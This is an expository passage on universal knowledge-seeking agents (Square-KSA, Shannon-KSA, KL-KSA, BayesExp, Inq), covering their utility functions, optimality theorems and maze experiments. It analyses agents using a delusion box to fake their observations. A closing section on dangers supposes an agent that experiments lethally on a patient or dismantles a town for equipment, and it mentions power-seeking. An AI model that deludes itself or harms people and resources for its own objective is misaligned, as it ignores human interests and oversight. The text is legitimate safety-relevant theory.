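Laurent Orseau also studied this agent on its own, for a reason unrelated to delusion. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a teacher to define its tasks by supplying rewards. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), he adds that a definition of general intelligence that depends on a teacher is arguably incomplete.

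His alternative is an agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely. He places it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations using the universal prior but takes no actions, and AIXI, which acts to earn reward. Like AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agent acts, but it judges its actions by how much they narrow down the set of programs that might be its world.

### Why an improbable history means knowledge

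The agent's utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is still the total initial weight of the programs consistent with the history. In deterministic worlds this weight falls only when an observation refutes programs, so an agent that wants ρ(h) to be low wants to refute as many programs, by weight, as it can. If the initial weights sum to 1, adding 1 to the utility turns it into 1 − ρ(h), the weight refuted so far. This brings the utility back into the range from 0 to 1 and leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

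An agent may be unsure of its next observation because it doesn't know which program is true, or because the world itself is noisy. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that deterministic worlds leave only the first source. If the agent can't predict its next observation with certainty, at least two surviving programs disagree about it, and whatever the agent observes will refute one of them. (In a noisy world, watching coin tosses would make the history less probable without revealing anything about how the world works.)

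Under the universal prior, the agent's progress can also be measured in bits. A surviving program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the weight of the history. If that weight has fallen to 2^(−20), no program shorter than 20 bits can still fit the history. Ring and Orseau therefore describe the agent as maximizing the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about its environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that reproduces that knowledge.

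The horizon function w(t, k) is 1 if k − t = m and 0 otherwise, so only the step m steps ahead counts. The knowledge-seeking agent loses nothing by this, because a refuted program stays refuted and ρ(h) at that step reflects everything learned until then. A reward agent with the same horizon function would ignore all the reward earned on the way. A larger m makes the knowledge-seeking agent more patient. Suppose a quick test would refute a tenth of the weight, and a laboratory ten steps away would allow the agent to refute half. With m = 5 the agent has time only for the quick test, but with m = 20 it can also walk to the laboratory.

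### Two measures of surprise

Orseau's agent comes in two versions. The one with utility −ρ(h) is Square-KSA, where KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent. To see where the name comes from, take an agent with no history yet that counts only the result of its next action. An observation with probability p leaves weight p, so the expected remaining weight is the sum of p² over the possible observations. The other version, Shannon-KSA, has the utility

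u(h) = −log ρ(h)

Its expected utility in the same situation is the sum of −p · log p. This is Claude Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Both versions are entropy-seeking agents and usually have similar preferences, but they can choose different experiments.

Suppose an agent knows that it is in one of four worlds and has time for one action, a or b.

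| World | Weight | Observation after a | Observation after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| q₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| q₃ | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| q₄ | 1/8 | 0 | 2 |

Action a separates the first world from the rest, so half the weight remains whatever the agent observes. Action b separates the last two worlds from each other and from the first two. With probability 3/4, the agent observes 0 after b and refutes only a quarter of the weight. Otherwise it identifies its world.

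| | Action a | Action b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected remaining weight (Square-KSA, lower is better) | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50 | 9/16 + 1/64 + 1/64 ≈ 0.59 | a |
| Expected surprise (Shannon-KSA, higher is better) | 1.00 bit | 0.31 + 0.375 + 0.375 ≈ 1.06 bits | b |

Square-KSA prefers the more dependable experiment, while Shannon-KSA prefers the one that occasionally resolves all uncertainty. Reducing the remaining weight from 1/8 to 1/1,024 would add only about 0.12 to Square-KSA's utility but 7 bits to Shannon-KSA's. Aslanides writes in his thesis that Shannon-KSA "loves rare events, and the rarer the better". Its utility has no upper limit, so it may have no best plan. A finite horizon avoids this problem. With three possible observations, the expected surprise of an m-step plan is at most m · log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per step.

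The two versions of the agent in the example no longer disagree if there is time for both actions and neither prevents the other. Each version then takes both actions and identifies the world, with an expected remaining weight of 0.34 and an expected surprise of 1.75 bits in either order. The choice between the two measures therefore matters most when the agent cannot perform every experiment, either because time is short or because one experiment makes another impossible.

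These choices depend on the prior. If all four worlds had weight 1/4, action b would leave an average weight of 0.375 against 0.625 for a, and it would yield 1.5 bits against 0.81, so both versions of the agent would choose b. A new prior changes what a reward agent expects but not its utility function. For the knowledge-seeking agent, it also changes what the agent values, because the utility function contains ρ. Aslanides calls knowledge an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior", where the model class is the set of worlds the agent considers possible.

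The exact form of the utility function also matters. Aslanides's thesis scores each new observation by its probability given the history so far and adds up the scores, whereas Aslanides and colleagues apply the formula to the whole history. The two methods are equivalent for Shannon-KSA, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but they differ for Square-KSA. In the four-world example, with two steps to plan and equal weight on both, scoring each observation separately makes the agent prefer *a* first, although both orders lead to the same final knowledge.

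Shannon-KSA's surprise also equals its information gain, which is the fall in its uncertainty about which world is true. That uncertainty starts at 1.75 bits and averages 0.75 bits after a and about 0.69 bits after b. The falls of 1.00 and 1.06 bits equal the expected surprises calculated earlier. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that the two objectives coincide for every class of deterministic environments.

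The same work gives an exception for programs that may stop printing, which leave some probability unassigned. In its example, an entropy-seeking agent assigns a value of only 0.432 to an action that distinguishes the possible worlds, so it prefers another action worth 0.5. Two equally likely worlds can produce these numbers. After the first action, each world continues with probability 0.1, and the two print different observations. Each observation then has a total probability of 0.05 and contributes about 0.216 bits. After the second action, both worlds continue with probability 0.5 and print the same observation, which contributes 0.5 bits even though it doesn't distinguish the worlds. If the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the first action is worth one bit and the second is worth zero, so in this case the agent prefers the action that distinguishes the worlds.

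### The optimality theorem

Orseau proves that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions: the value of its behaviour converges over time to the best value achievable in the true world. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero, so it permits occasional lapses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states the result for all deterministic computable environments. The agent there has a finite lifetime, which may depend on the current step, and only knowledge acquired by the end of that lifetime counts.

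The horizon must be chosen carefully because an agent can put off learning forever. Under Ring and Orseau's horizon function, the only step that counts is the one m steps ahead of the present. For example, suppose a telescope works only once and gets sharper with every step it stays closed. The best plan is always to open it just before the step that counts. But that step moves back by one each time the agent waits, so the agent keeps waiting and never looks. It would make the same mistake even if it knew its world perfectly.

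An agent that sets a new deadline only when the last one arrives avoids this problem because it carries out its own plans. A short argument shows why Square-KSA with such a horizon can't keep missing chances to learn.

The weight of the history, ρ(h), never rises. As in the count of prediction errors, it also never falls below ρ(q), the weight of the true program q. So ρ(h) converges, and the weight the agent refutes between one deadline and the next shrinks towards zero.

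Once ρ(h) has nearly levelled off, almost all the remaining weight belongs to programs that the agent's future observations will never refute. Those programs all correctly predict these observations, and the observations will refute almost nothing. So the amount that the agent expects to refute before the next deadline also shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the agent kept missing good experiments, so that infinitely often some available plan would, in the true world, refute at least 0.01 of the weight by the next deadline. The agent always gives the true program a probability of at least ρ(q), and the plan can't refute less than zero in any other world, so the agent must expect it to refute at least 0.01 · ρ(q). Because the agent chooses the plan with the highest expectation, it would expect to refute at least that much infinitely often. But its expectations shrink to zero, which is a contradiction.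 Missed chances of this size must therefore eventually stop, and the same holds for any other size above zero. The argument also works for Shannon-KSA if the deadlines are a fixed number of steps apart.

The argument doesn't limit how long the agent can overlook a useful experiment before the contradiction arises. In a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, ρ(q) is 2^(−1,000), so this could take an extremely long time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will end up with a single program, because, as in the example of the light, there are always wrong programs that haven't yet made a wrong prediction.

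Asymptotic optimality also compares an agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. Aslanides gives the example of a trap, a state with very low reward and no way out. An agent that has fallen in counts as optimal because none of its actions is better than any other. A knowledge-seeking agent that breaks all its instruments could also count as optimal, because it can no longer learn anything.

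### Why a reward agent can stop exploring

The argument depends on experiments never having negative value for a knowledge-seeking agent. At worst, an experiment refutes no programs, so even a small probability of refuting some gives it positive expected value. A reward agent, by contrast, can lose reward in worlds where an experiment fails. If those worlds have enough weight, it is rational for the agent not to experiment.

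It may then decline forever. In the two-button example, an agent that gives q₁ too little weight presses A, learns nothing from it, and faces the same decision at the next step. If q₁ is true, the agent keeps earning 0.4 per step when B would earn it 1. AIXI's prior covers far more worlds, but Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can also settle into inferior behaviour of this kind.

A knowledge-seeking agent presses B at the first opportunity if its horizon ends with that press, because it already knows what A will show. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the advantage by the fact that such agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation. Their guarantee applies only to knowledge, however, so Square-KSA would still press B if doing so also cost a lot of money.

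### Statement 4: the delusion box

Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". If the agent programs the box to print 0 at every step, as the prediction agent might, it never refutes any of the programs that contain a box, so the weight of the history can't fall below their combined weight. If it observes the inner environment instead, it can refute many of them and bring the weight down towards that of the true program alone.

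With the numbers used earlier for the prediction agent, Shannon-KSA stops at about 20 bits with the feed of zeros but could in principle reach 1,000 bits in the inner environment. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks the errors that the prediction agent tried to avoid.

A cleverer program d for the box wouldn't help the agent tell worlds apart. The agent observes o = d(oₑ) and knows d because it chose the program. If two worlds with a box produce the same oₑ, they also produce the same o, so d can hide differences between worlds but can't create them.

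The word "consistently" is needed because the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to try the box. One use can refute either a program with a box or an otherwise identical program without one. The agent also has a reason to try the box again later if some surviving programs predict that it will stop working. Its objective therefore gives it a reason to make the discovery that Ring and Orseau had to assume for the other three agents.

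Ring and Orseau's formal argument, however, is about the informed agent, which already knows the true environment but still has the utility −ρ(h). It resembles a teacher who knows the answer and picks the experiments that would convince a student fastest. They say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. The optimality theorem partly supports this expectation, but it concerns value, and two agents can achieve similar values while acting differently. If the remaining weight is already 2^(−20), Square-KSA loses less than a millionth of a unit of utility by spending all the time left before the deadline in the box.

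The learning agent's own comparison gives better support. Among worlds that contain a box, using the box can't distinguish more of them than watching the inner environment would. The only advantage of using it is to test whether it exists and works. Once the agent is nearly sure of that and still has much to learn about the world outside the box, watching the inner environment is the better experiment.

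Ring and Orseau also argue that this agent doesn't turn into a mere survival agent when the environment can alter its program. From this and the preceding arguments, they conclude that it may be the best suited to become an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is less impressed, noting that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized. He is looking for a way to keep agents with many different human-designed goals from deluding themselves, and designing a robot to seek knowledge doesn't serve a goal such as having it climb a mountain.

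Hibbard also attaches two conditions to Statement 4 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The agent must be unable to predict the environment, and the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. An agent that could predict everything outside the box would learn as little there as from a feed of zeros, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

The condition on randomness is harder to satisfy in practice. A program that only looks random, such as one that prints the digits of π, is no use to the agent, because it chose the program and can compute the digits itself. But if there are three possible observations, a box with a real source of chance could supply 1.58 bits of surprise at every step, the most that any environment could offer. Shannon-KSA would then have no reason to observe anything else.

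## The knowledge-seeking agent in worlds with noise

Any source of true randomness, not just a random delusion box, is enough to distract a knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau acknowledged this in 2013, telling Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that his original agent can mistake noise for information and might watch a detuned television forever. He added that one could well call this self-delusion.

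The agent had seemed immune because it learns nothing from observations it chose itself. In the same interview, Orseau suspected, without being sure, that seeking knowledge is the only non-trivial objective that an agent can't fake in this way. The argument fails for static, which the agent can't predict but learns nothing from seeing. The fault lies in how Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA measure knowledge. Both treat improbable observations as informative, which is correct only in a deterministic world.

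### Two reasons for surprise

In a noisy world, a hypothesis gives each possible observation a probability instead of naming the one that will occur. Call such a hypothesis ν, and write ν(o | ha) for the probability it gives to observation o. The agent's current belief in ν is w(ν | h). Its prediction is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by belief:

ρ(o | ha) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(o | ha)

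This average is also called the mixture. An observation now rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. Instead, it shifts belief by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | hao) = w(ν | h) · ν(o | ha) / ρ(o | ha)

The agent's belief in a hypothesis rises if the hypothesis assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it assigned a lower one. When every ν(o | ha) is 0 or 1, the rule reduces to eliminating programs, as described earlier.

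Aslanides points out that the mixture formula represents the two sources of surprise separately, with the agent's uncertainty in the weights w(ν | h) and the noise in the probabilities ν(o | ha).

Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins at each step. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers these two values equally likely. The agent knows that coin B is fair. It therefore assigns probability 0.5 to heads on the first toss of either coin. The entropy of that toss is 1 bit in both cases, so Shannon-KSA has no preference between the coins.

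The agent can learn only from coin A. If coin A lands heads, the agent's belief that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas if coin B lands heads, the agent's beliefs stay the same.

Shannon-KSA soon stops tossing coin A. After one toss comes up heads, the agent expects heads again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the entropy of the next toss falls to 0.68 bits. The entropy of a toss of coin B is still one bit. An agent that counts only its next observation therefore switches to coin B, although it still has a 10% chance of being wrong about coin A. It never switches back, because tossing coin B doesn't change the entropy of either coin's next toss.

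Replacing coin B with a fair four-sided die makes the preference stronger. The agent expects 2 bits from each roll, so it rolls the die from the start and never flips coin A. Square-KSA makes the same choice because it prefers observations with a low average probability, which is 1/4 for the die and 1/2 for coin A. Planning further ahead does not change the choice, since over 100 steps the agent expects 200 bits from the die and about 48 from coin A, of which at most one bit concerns the coin's bias.

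### Information gain

The remedy is to measure the change in the agent's beliefs directly. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs,

Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w(ν) · log w(ν)

with logarithms to base 2. Information gain is the fall in this uncertainty. The first toss of coin A reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 whichever way it lands, a gain of 0.53 bits. Coin B gives a gain of zero.

A single observation can also make the agent less certain. If coin A lands heads and then tails, the agent returns to its original beliefs, so the second toss has a gain of −0.53 bits. Before the second toss, though, the agent expects heads with probability 0.82, which would gain it 0.374 bits. The expected gain is 0.82 × 0.374 − 0.18 × 0.531, or about 0.21 bits.

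Aslanides derives a general formula for the expected gain. To shorten the notation, leave out the history and the action, and write w(ν | o) for the belief in ν after observing o. The expected gain is

Σₒ ρ(o) · [Ent(w) − Ent(w(· | o))]

= Σₒ Σ_ν ρ(o) · w(ν | o) · log w(ν | o) − Σ_ν w(ν) · log w(ν)

By Bayes' rule, ρ(o) · w(ν | o) equals w(ν) · ν(o), which replaces the first factors in the double sum. The probabilities ν(o) add up to 1, so the last sum can also be spread over the observations. Combining the two logarithms gives

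= Σ_ν w(ν) Σₒ ν(o) · log [w(ν | o) / w(ν)]

Bayes' rule also makes the ratio inside the logarithm equal to ν(o) / ρ(o), so the expected gain is

= Σ_ν w(ν) Σₒ ν(o) · log [ν(o) / ρ(o)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ν and ρ, written KL(ν‖ρ). When ν is true, it is the average extra surprise, in bits, from expecting ρ instead of ν. It is zero if ν and ρ make the same predictions and positive otherwise. The expected information gain is the average KL divergence between each hypothesis and the mixture, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, so it can't be negative.

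For coin A, the hypothesis that favours heads has a divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The other hypothesis has the same divergence by symmetry, so the average is 0.53 bits, as before. For coin B, both hypotheses agree with the mixture, so the divergence is zero.

An experiment is therefore informative to the extent that the hypotheses disagree about its result. If the fraction in the logarithm is split into a difference, the formula also shows what the entropy seeker was counting:

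entropy of the next observation = expected information gain + average entropy within each hypothesis

The last term is the noise.

| Next observation | Entropy (bits) | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, first toss | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Coin A, second toss | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Coin B, any toss | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four-sided die, any roll | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

In a deterministic world the noise is zero, which is why Shannon-KSA worked there. An information-seeking agent starts with coin A and never has a reason to prefer coin B or the die, since they give it no information. The information it expects from coin A also shrinks, from 0.53 bits on the first toss to 0.21 on the second and 0.12 on the third, and the total can't exceed the 1 bit it lacked at the start.

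Under the same measure, an agent that seeks information has no reason to keep a random delusion box switched on if the box scrambles observations with dice whose odds are known and the same under every hypothesis. The scrambling can raise the entropy of the observations, but a scrambled observation can't carry more information about the world than the original did.

### Worlds that may end

Noise also explains the earlier example in which programs may stop printing and an entropy-seeking agent prefers a useless action to one that distinguishes two worlds. The only random event is whether the world continues. Its probability is the same in both worlds, so observing it doesn't help the agent learn which one is real. But with the useless action, the event is as random as a fair coin toss, and the agent counts that randomness as a reason to choose the action.

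The formula for expected gain gives 0.1 bits for the useful action and zero for the useless one. An information-seeking agent would choose the useful action even with the unnormalized prior, whose probabilities have not been rescaled to sum to 1.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* recommends the rescaling because the entropy seeker can otherwise wrongly count entropy from worlds that end as knowledge. Rescaling removes the semimeasure loss, which is the probability a hypothesis leaves unassigned because it may stop producing observations. This corrects the choice in this example, but the rescaled agent would still watch a detuned television, which never stops producing observations. Rescaling also makes an agent plan as if the world were certain to continue.

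### What counts as noise

Information gain keeps the agent from seeking out noise only if its hypotheses include noisy ones. The agents in the earlier sections had deterministic programs as hypotheses and represented a noisy world as a mixture of them. In such a mixture, each possible sequence of coin tosses belongs to a different world, so each toss of a fair coin rules out half of the remaining worlds and counts as a full bit of information. An information-seeking agent with only deterministic hypotheses would therefore watch the television just as Shannon-KSA does.

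The hypothesis that the coin is fair changes this, because it covers every possible sequence of results. Programs with specific results written into them are still alternatives, but they must be roughly one bit longer for each result they predict correctly. As the agent becomes more convinced that the coin is fair, it has less to learn from each toss.

The agent may need some time to reach that point. Suppose it knows nothing about a coin, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It expects to gain about 0.28 bits of information from the first toss. After n tosses, for large n, it expects about 0.72/n bits from the next, which is 0.007 bits after a hundred tosses. The agent never loses all interest in the coin, but it soon expects to learn more from a step spent on almost anything unexplored.

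This fits what Orseau told Muehlhauser, that the new agent would probably behave better even in deterministic worlds because it would not stay too long with one source of information and might explore elsewhere before coming back. His claim is consistent with the result that entropy and information coincide for deterministic environments, because that result assumes that all the agent's hypotheses are deterministic. An agent that also considers noisy hypotheses doesn't know that its world is deterministic, and it can mistake a source for noise before finding the rule behind it.

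Such a rule can be far from obvious, as when a computer generates static from a 100-bit seed. An agent with unlimited computing power can learn at most 100 bits about the seed from this static, after which it can predict every further pixel. A real machine might never find the seed, and it would lose little by treating the static as noise.

### The information-seeking agent and its theorems

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an agent with this objective, called KL-KSA. Their definition allows any countable set of stochastic environments and any prior over them, but they concentrate on the set of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. Designers can also use information gain as a bonus that makes a reward agent explore, but for KL-KSA it is the whole objective.

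KL-KSA chooses the plan with the highest expected information gain up to its horizon. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives a version for a finite lifetime, in which the KL divergence compares predictions for the entire sequence of observations until the lifetime ends. The resulting expected gain equals the sum of the expected gains of the individual steps. For example, two tosses of coin A have an expected gain of 0.53 + 0.21 = 0.74 bits. Because the agent evaluates whole sequences, it will cross a corridor where there is nothing to learn if a good experiment lies at the other end.

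The main theorem is that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This is a stronger result than AIXI's, which is guaranteed to learn only how much reward its own policy will bring. An agent that always tosses coin B can predict its observations as well as possible and still know nothing about coin A.

A simplified argument shows where the stronger result comes from. Suppose the agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and always takes the action with the highest expected information gain on the next step. Its uncertainty can't fall below zero, so its expected total gain over its lifetime is at most 10 bits. The best action can therefore have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more on at most 1,000 steps, on average.

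After the last of these steps, no available action has an expected gain that large. The expected gain is the hypotheses' average divergence from the mixture, so every hypothesis that still has substantial weight must predict nearly the same as the mixture for every available action, including those the agent will never take. The true hypothesis keeps some of its weight with probability 1, so the agent's predictions approach the truth as the threshold falls from 0.01 towards zero.

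Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem covers only what is still possible from the agent's present situation. For example, if the agent has burned a letter without reading it, later experiments may never reveal what the letter said.

Sources differ on where KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal. Aslanides states that it is asymptotically optimal in general environments, with information gain as the measure of value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* claims strong asymptotic optimality only for deterministic computable environments, where the entropy-seeking agent has this property too. The ability to predict the outcomes of untaken actions doesn't depend on which statement is right, and it is more useful than optimality to someone who wants to know what the agent has learned.

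### Traps

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one could wrongly expect the opposite by taking knowledge-seeking to mean learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because it could then predict perfectly for the rest of its life.

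The prediction-seeking agent has an incentive to enter a trap where it can predict everything, but KL-KSA doesn't, because predicting perfectly inside the trap wouldn't reduce its uncertainty about the world outside. When all the hypotheses agree on what a trap contains, entering it gives the agent no information and prevents it from experimenting anywhere else.

An unknown trap is a harder case. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to an ordinary room or to a dark cell that the agent can never leave, and the agent could learn another 10 bits elsewhere. Opening the door yields 1 bit, since the agent will see where it is. The agent expects 1 + 10/2 = 6 bits if it opens the door first, because it has an even chance of losing the other 10, and 11 bits if it opens the door last.

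KL-KSA therefore leaves the door closed until it has learned what it can elsewhere. It then opens the door, because that is the only source of information left. If the agent knew that the door was a trap, it would never open it.

Reward agents face a related difficulty. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Such an agent has to keep trying things to be sure of missing no reward, and eventually one of them is a trap. The theorem concerns reward, so it doesn't contradict the result about KL-KSA, but an agent that wants to know the outcome of every available action has its own reason to try dangerous ones.

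### Experiments with a noise source

Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in various toy experiments. Aslanides later used the browser program AIXIJS to compare it with both entropy-seeking agents. He believed these were the first experiments to compare the three.

Aslanides's "Hooked on noise" experiment places a noise source, a tile that emits random observations, next to the agent's starting position in a grid maze. The observations are all equally likely and come from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. A tile with 1,000 possible observations, for example, would supply about 10 bits of entropy at every step. Aslanides measures exploration by the share of reachable tiles the agent visits. He typically ran his agents for 200 steps, had them plan six steps ahead, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

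Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stopped exploring and watched the noise source constantly. Their curves on the plot are so similar that one hides the other. KL-KSA ignored the noise source and explored the maze normally.

Aslanides designed the maze to trap the entropy seekers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The test was also easy for KL-KSA. Watching the source didn't change its beliefs, which means its model already treated the tile as noise. The agent only had to choose between known noise and an unexplored maze. With a television it had never seen, it would also have to work out that the source was noise.

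Another experiment used the standard maze, with its single dispenser and no special noise source. Aslanides gave the agents two models of this maze. In one, the agent knows there is exactly one dispenser and has to learn only its location. In the other, any tile might be a dispenser, independently of the others. The scores are the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

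| Agent | Model with one dispenser | Model with independent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA explored the most with either model. With independent tiles, it led Shannon-KSA by 26 points, far more than variation between runs could explain. With a single dispenser, it led both other agents by about 11 points, a little over twice the standard error, so that result is less certain.

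The dispenser may account for part of the difference. It dispenses reward with probability 0.75, so each step provides 0.81 bits of entropy even when the agent knows everything about the dispenser. Shannon-KSA therefore has a reason to stay on the tile when it has nothing left to learn there.

The gap between the two columns comes from the models. With independent tiles, finding the dispenser gives KL-KSA no information about the other tiles, so it keeps exploring. It had visited over 90% of the maze on average after 100 steps. In one run it still had a little to learn at step 200, long after visiting every reachable tile.

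With a single dispenser, KL-KSA's score depends heavily on luck. In some runs it finds the dispenser almost at once, and in others only after searching most of the maze. Finding it removes all the agent's uncertainty, because the dispenser's location was the only thing it didn't know. Every action then has a value of zero, so the program breaks the tie at random and the agent wanders through the maze until the run ends.

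## Uses and dangers of knowledge-seeking

In 2011 Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to become an artificial general intelligence. Unlike a reward agent, it has no lasting reason to use the delusion box and doesn't come to care only about survival.

In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau also pointed out that a knowledge-seeking agent never has to choose between exploring and exploiting, which he described as unifying epistemic rationality (holding accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving goals). But when Muehlhauser asked about practical routes to general intelligence, Orseau named approximations of AIXI and reinforcement learning as promising, and both pursue reward.

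### What the agent ignores

A knowledge-seeking agent does not do the tasks people set for it. Hibbard raised this objection in 2012, and a run of KL-KSA by Aslanides and colleagues illustrates it. In the maze with independent tiles, the agent found the reward dispenser early. At step 172 it was exploring elsewhere, although standing on the dispenser would have earned it about 75 points per step.

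KL-KSA's attitude to people is more worrying. Its utility is the change in its own beliefs, so it values people only as sources of observations and places no value on someone it understands completely. Curiosity gives it a reason to keep people alive for a while, because killing someone is irreversible, like opening the door that might lead to a cell. KL-KSA postpones such steps while they would prevent it from learning other things, but it eventually takes them if it can learn something from them. For example, an agent that wanted to know the lethal dose of a drug would learn everything else it could from a patient before testing a dose that might kill them.

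Experiments also use up resources. Suppose KL-KSA has 100 steps left and far more than 100 bits of uncertainty. Using its own camera would yield 0.1 bits per step, or 10 bits in all. It could instead spend 20 steps dismantling a town for steel and cable to build an observatory that yields 1 bit per step, for a total of 80 bits. It will build the observatory unless it would learn more by studying the town. KL-KSA can never expect to gain more bits than its initial uncertainty, but that limit is too high to protect the town here.

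The objections about people and resources follow from the agent's definition, but few publications seem to discuss them. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) come closest in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, where they warn that even an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity could seek power in ways that conflict with human interests.

### BayesExp: exploring in bursts

A designer who wants a task done can keep reward as the objective and use information gain only to guide exploration. Reward alone may not keep an agent exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a reward agent that explores at first and can then stop permanently.

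The agent has two buttons. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one either gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky button giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i. It discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, and its values are weighted averages, so always pressing the safe button has a value of 0.5.

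At step 0 the risky button has a 1/4 chance of paying already. A single try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, so trying beats never trying. Now suppose the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if the button paid at once in every other world, another try would be worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46

which is less than 0.5. The agent keeps to the safe button from then on. If the risky button starts paying at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

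BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, combines AIXI with KL-KSA to prevent this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule for switching between them. At step t, the agent compares the most information it could expect to gain up to its horizon with a threshold εₜ, which falls towards zero over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent follows KL-KSA's plan for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan that maximizes expected reward, then compares again.

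The effective horizon is the number of steps after which at most a share εₜ of the agent's total discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 22 steps when the threshold εₜ is 0.1 and 44 steps when εₜ is 0.01. As the threshold falls, the agent needs less reason to explore, and each burst of exploration lasts longer.

In the button example, an agent that has pressed only the safe button since step 100 assigns a probability of about 0.5% to the risky button giving a reward at step 200. Pressing it is a poor choice for reward, but the expected information gain is about 0.044 bits. If the threshold has fallen to 0.04, BayesExp begins a 31-step burst of exploration. In the world where the risky button has given rewards since step 150, the agent discovers this during the burst.

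BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones, if its prior has finite entropy. Because the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, its bursts of exploration become rarer, and the fraction of its time they take up tends to zero.

Aslanides notes, however, that these bursts of exploration recur infinitely often, which asymptotic optimality requires. Each burst makes the agent ignore reward for nearly all of its discounted future, 96% of it when the threshold is 0.04. The agent's value can therefore drop sharply and repeatedly, however late in its life. Designers also have to choose the schedule of thresholds, which the theorem leaves almost entirely open.

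### Inq: exploring by chance

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) remove these drops by having the agent explore at random. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A random policy has an advantage because it can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring falls to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

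The agent, called Inq (for "inquisitive"), considers expeditions of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan that maximizes expected information gain over m steps. At each step Inq may start a new expedition or continue one that it could have started earlier. It takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability

min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected gain of the expedition }

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. With the remaining probability, it maximizes expected reward. The first term in the braces keeps the total from exceeding 1.

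Inq makes a fresh random choice at every step, so it never commits to an expedition. The probability of exploring is capped at 1/2 for a one-step expedition and at 1/36 per step for a three-step expedition, so Inq draws all three steps in succession with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. An agent that bound itself to long expeditions would avoid this apparent waste, but its value would drop as BayesExp's does. In the button example at step 200, with η = 1, Inq presses the risky button with a probability of at least 4%.

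The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, like KL-KSA's main theorem, relies on the total information to be gained being finite. Inq always has some chance of completing an informative expedition, so the information it can expect to gain from one must shrink to zero. Inq's predictions then become accurate for every plan of a given length. Its probability of exploring also shrinks to zero, so it eventually loses almost no reward by exploring.

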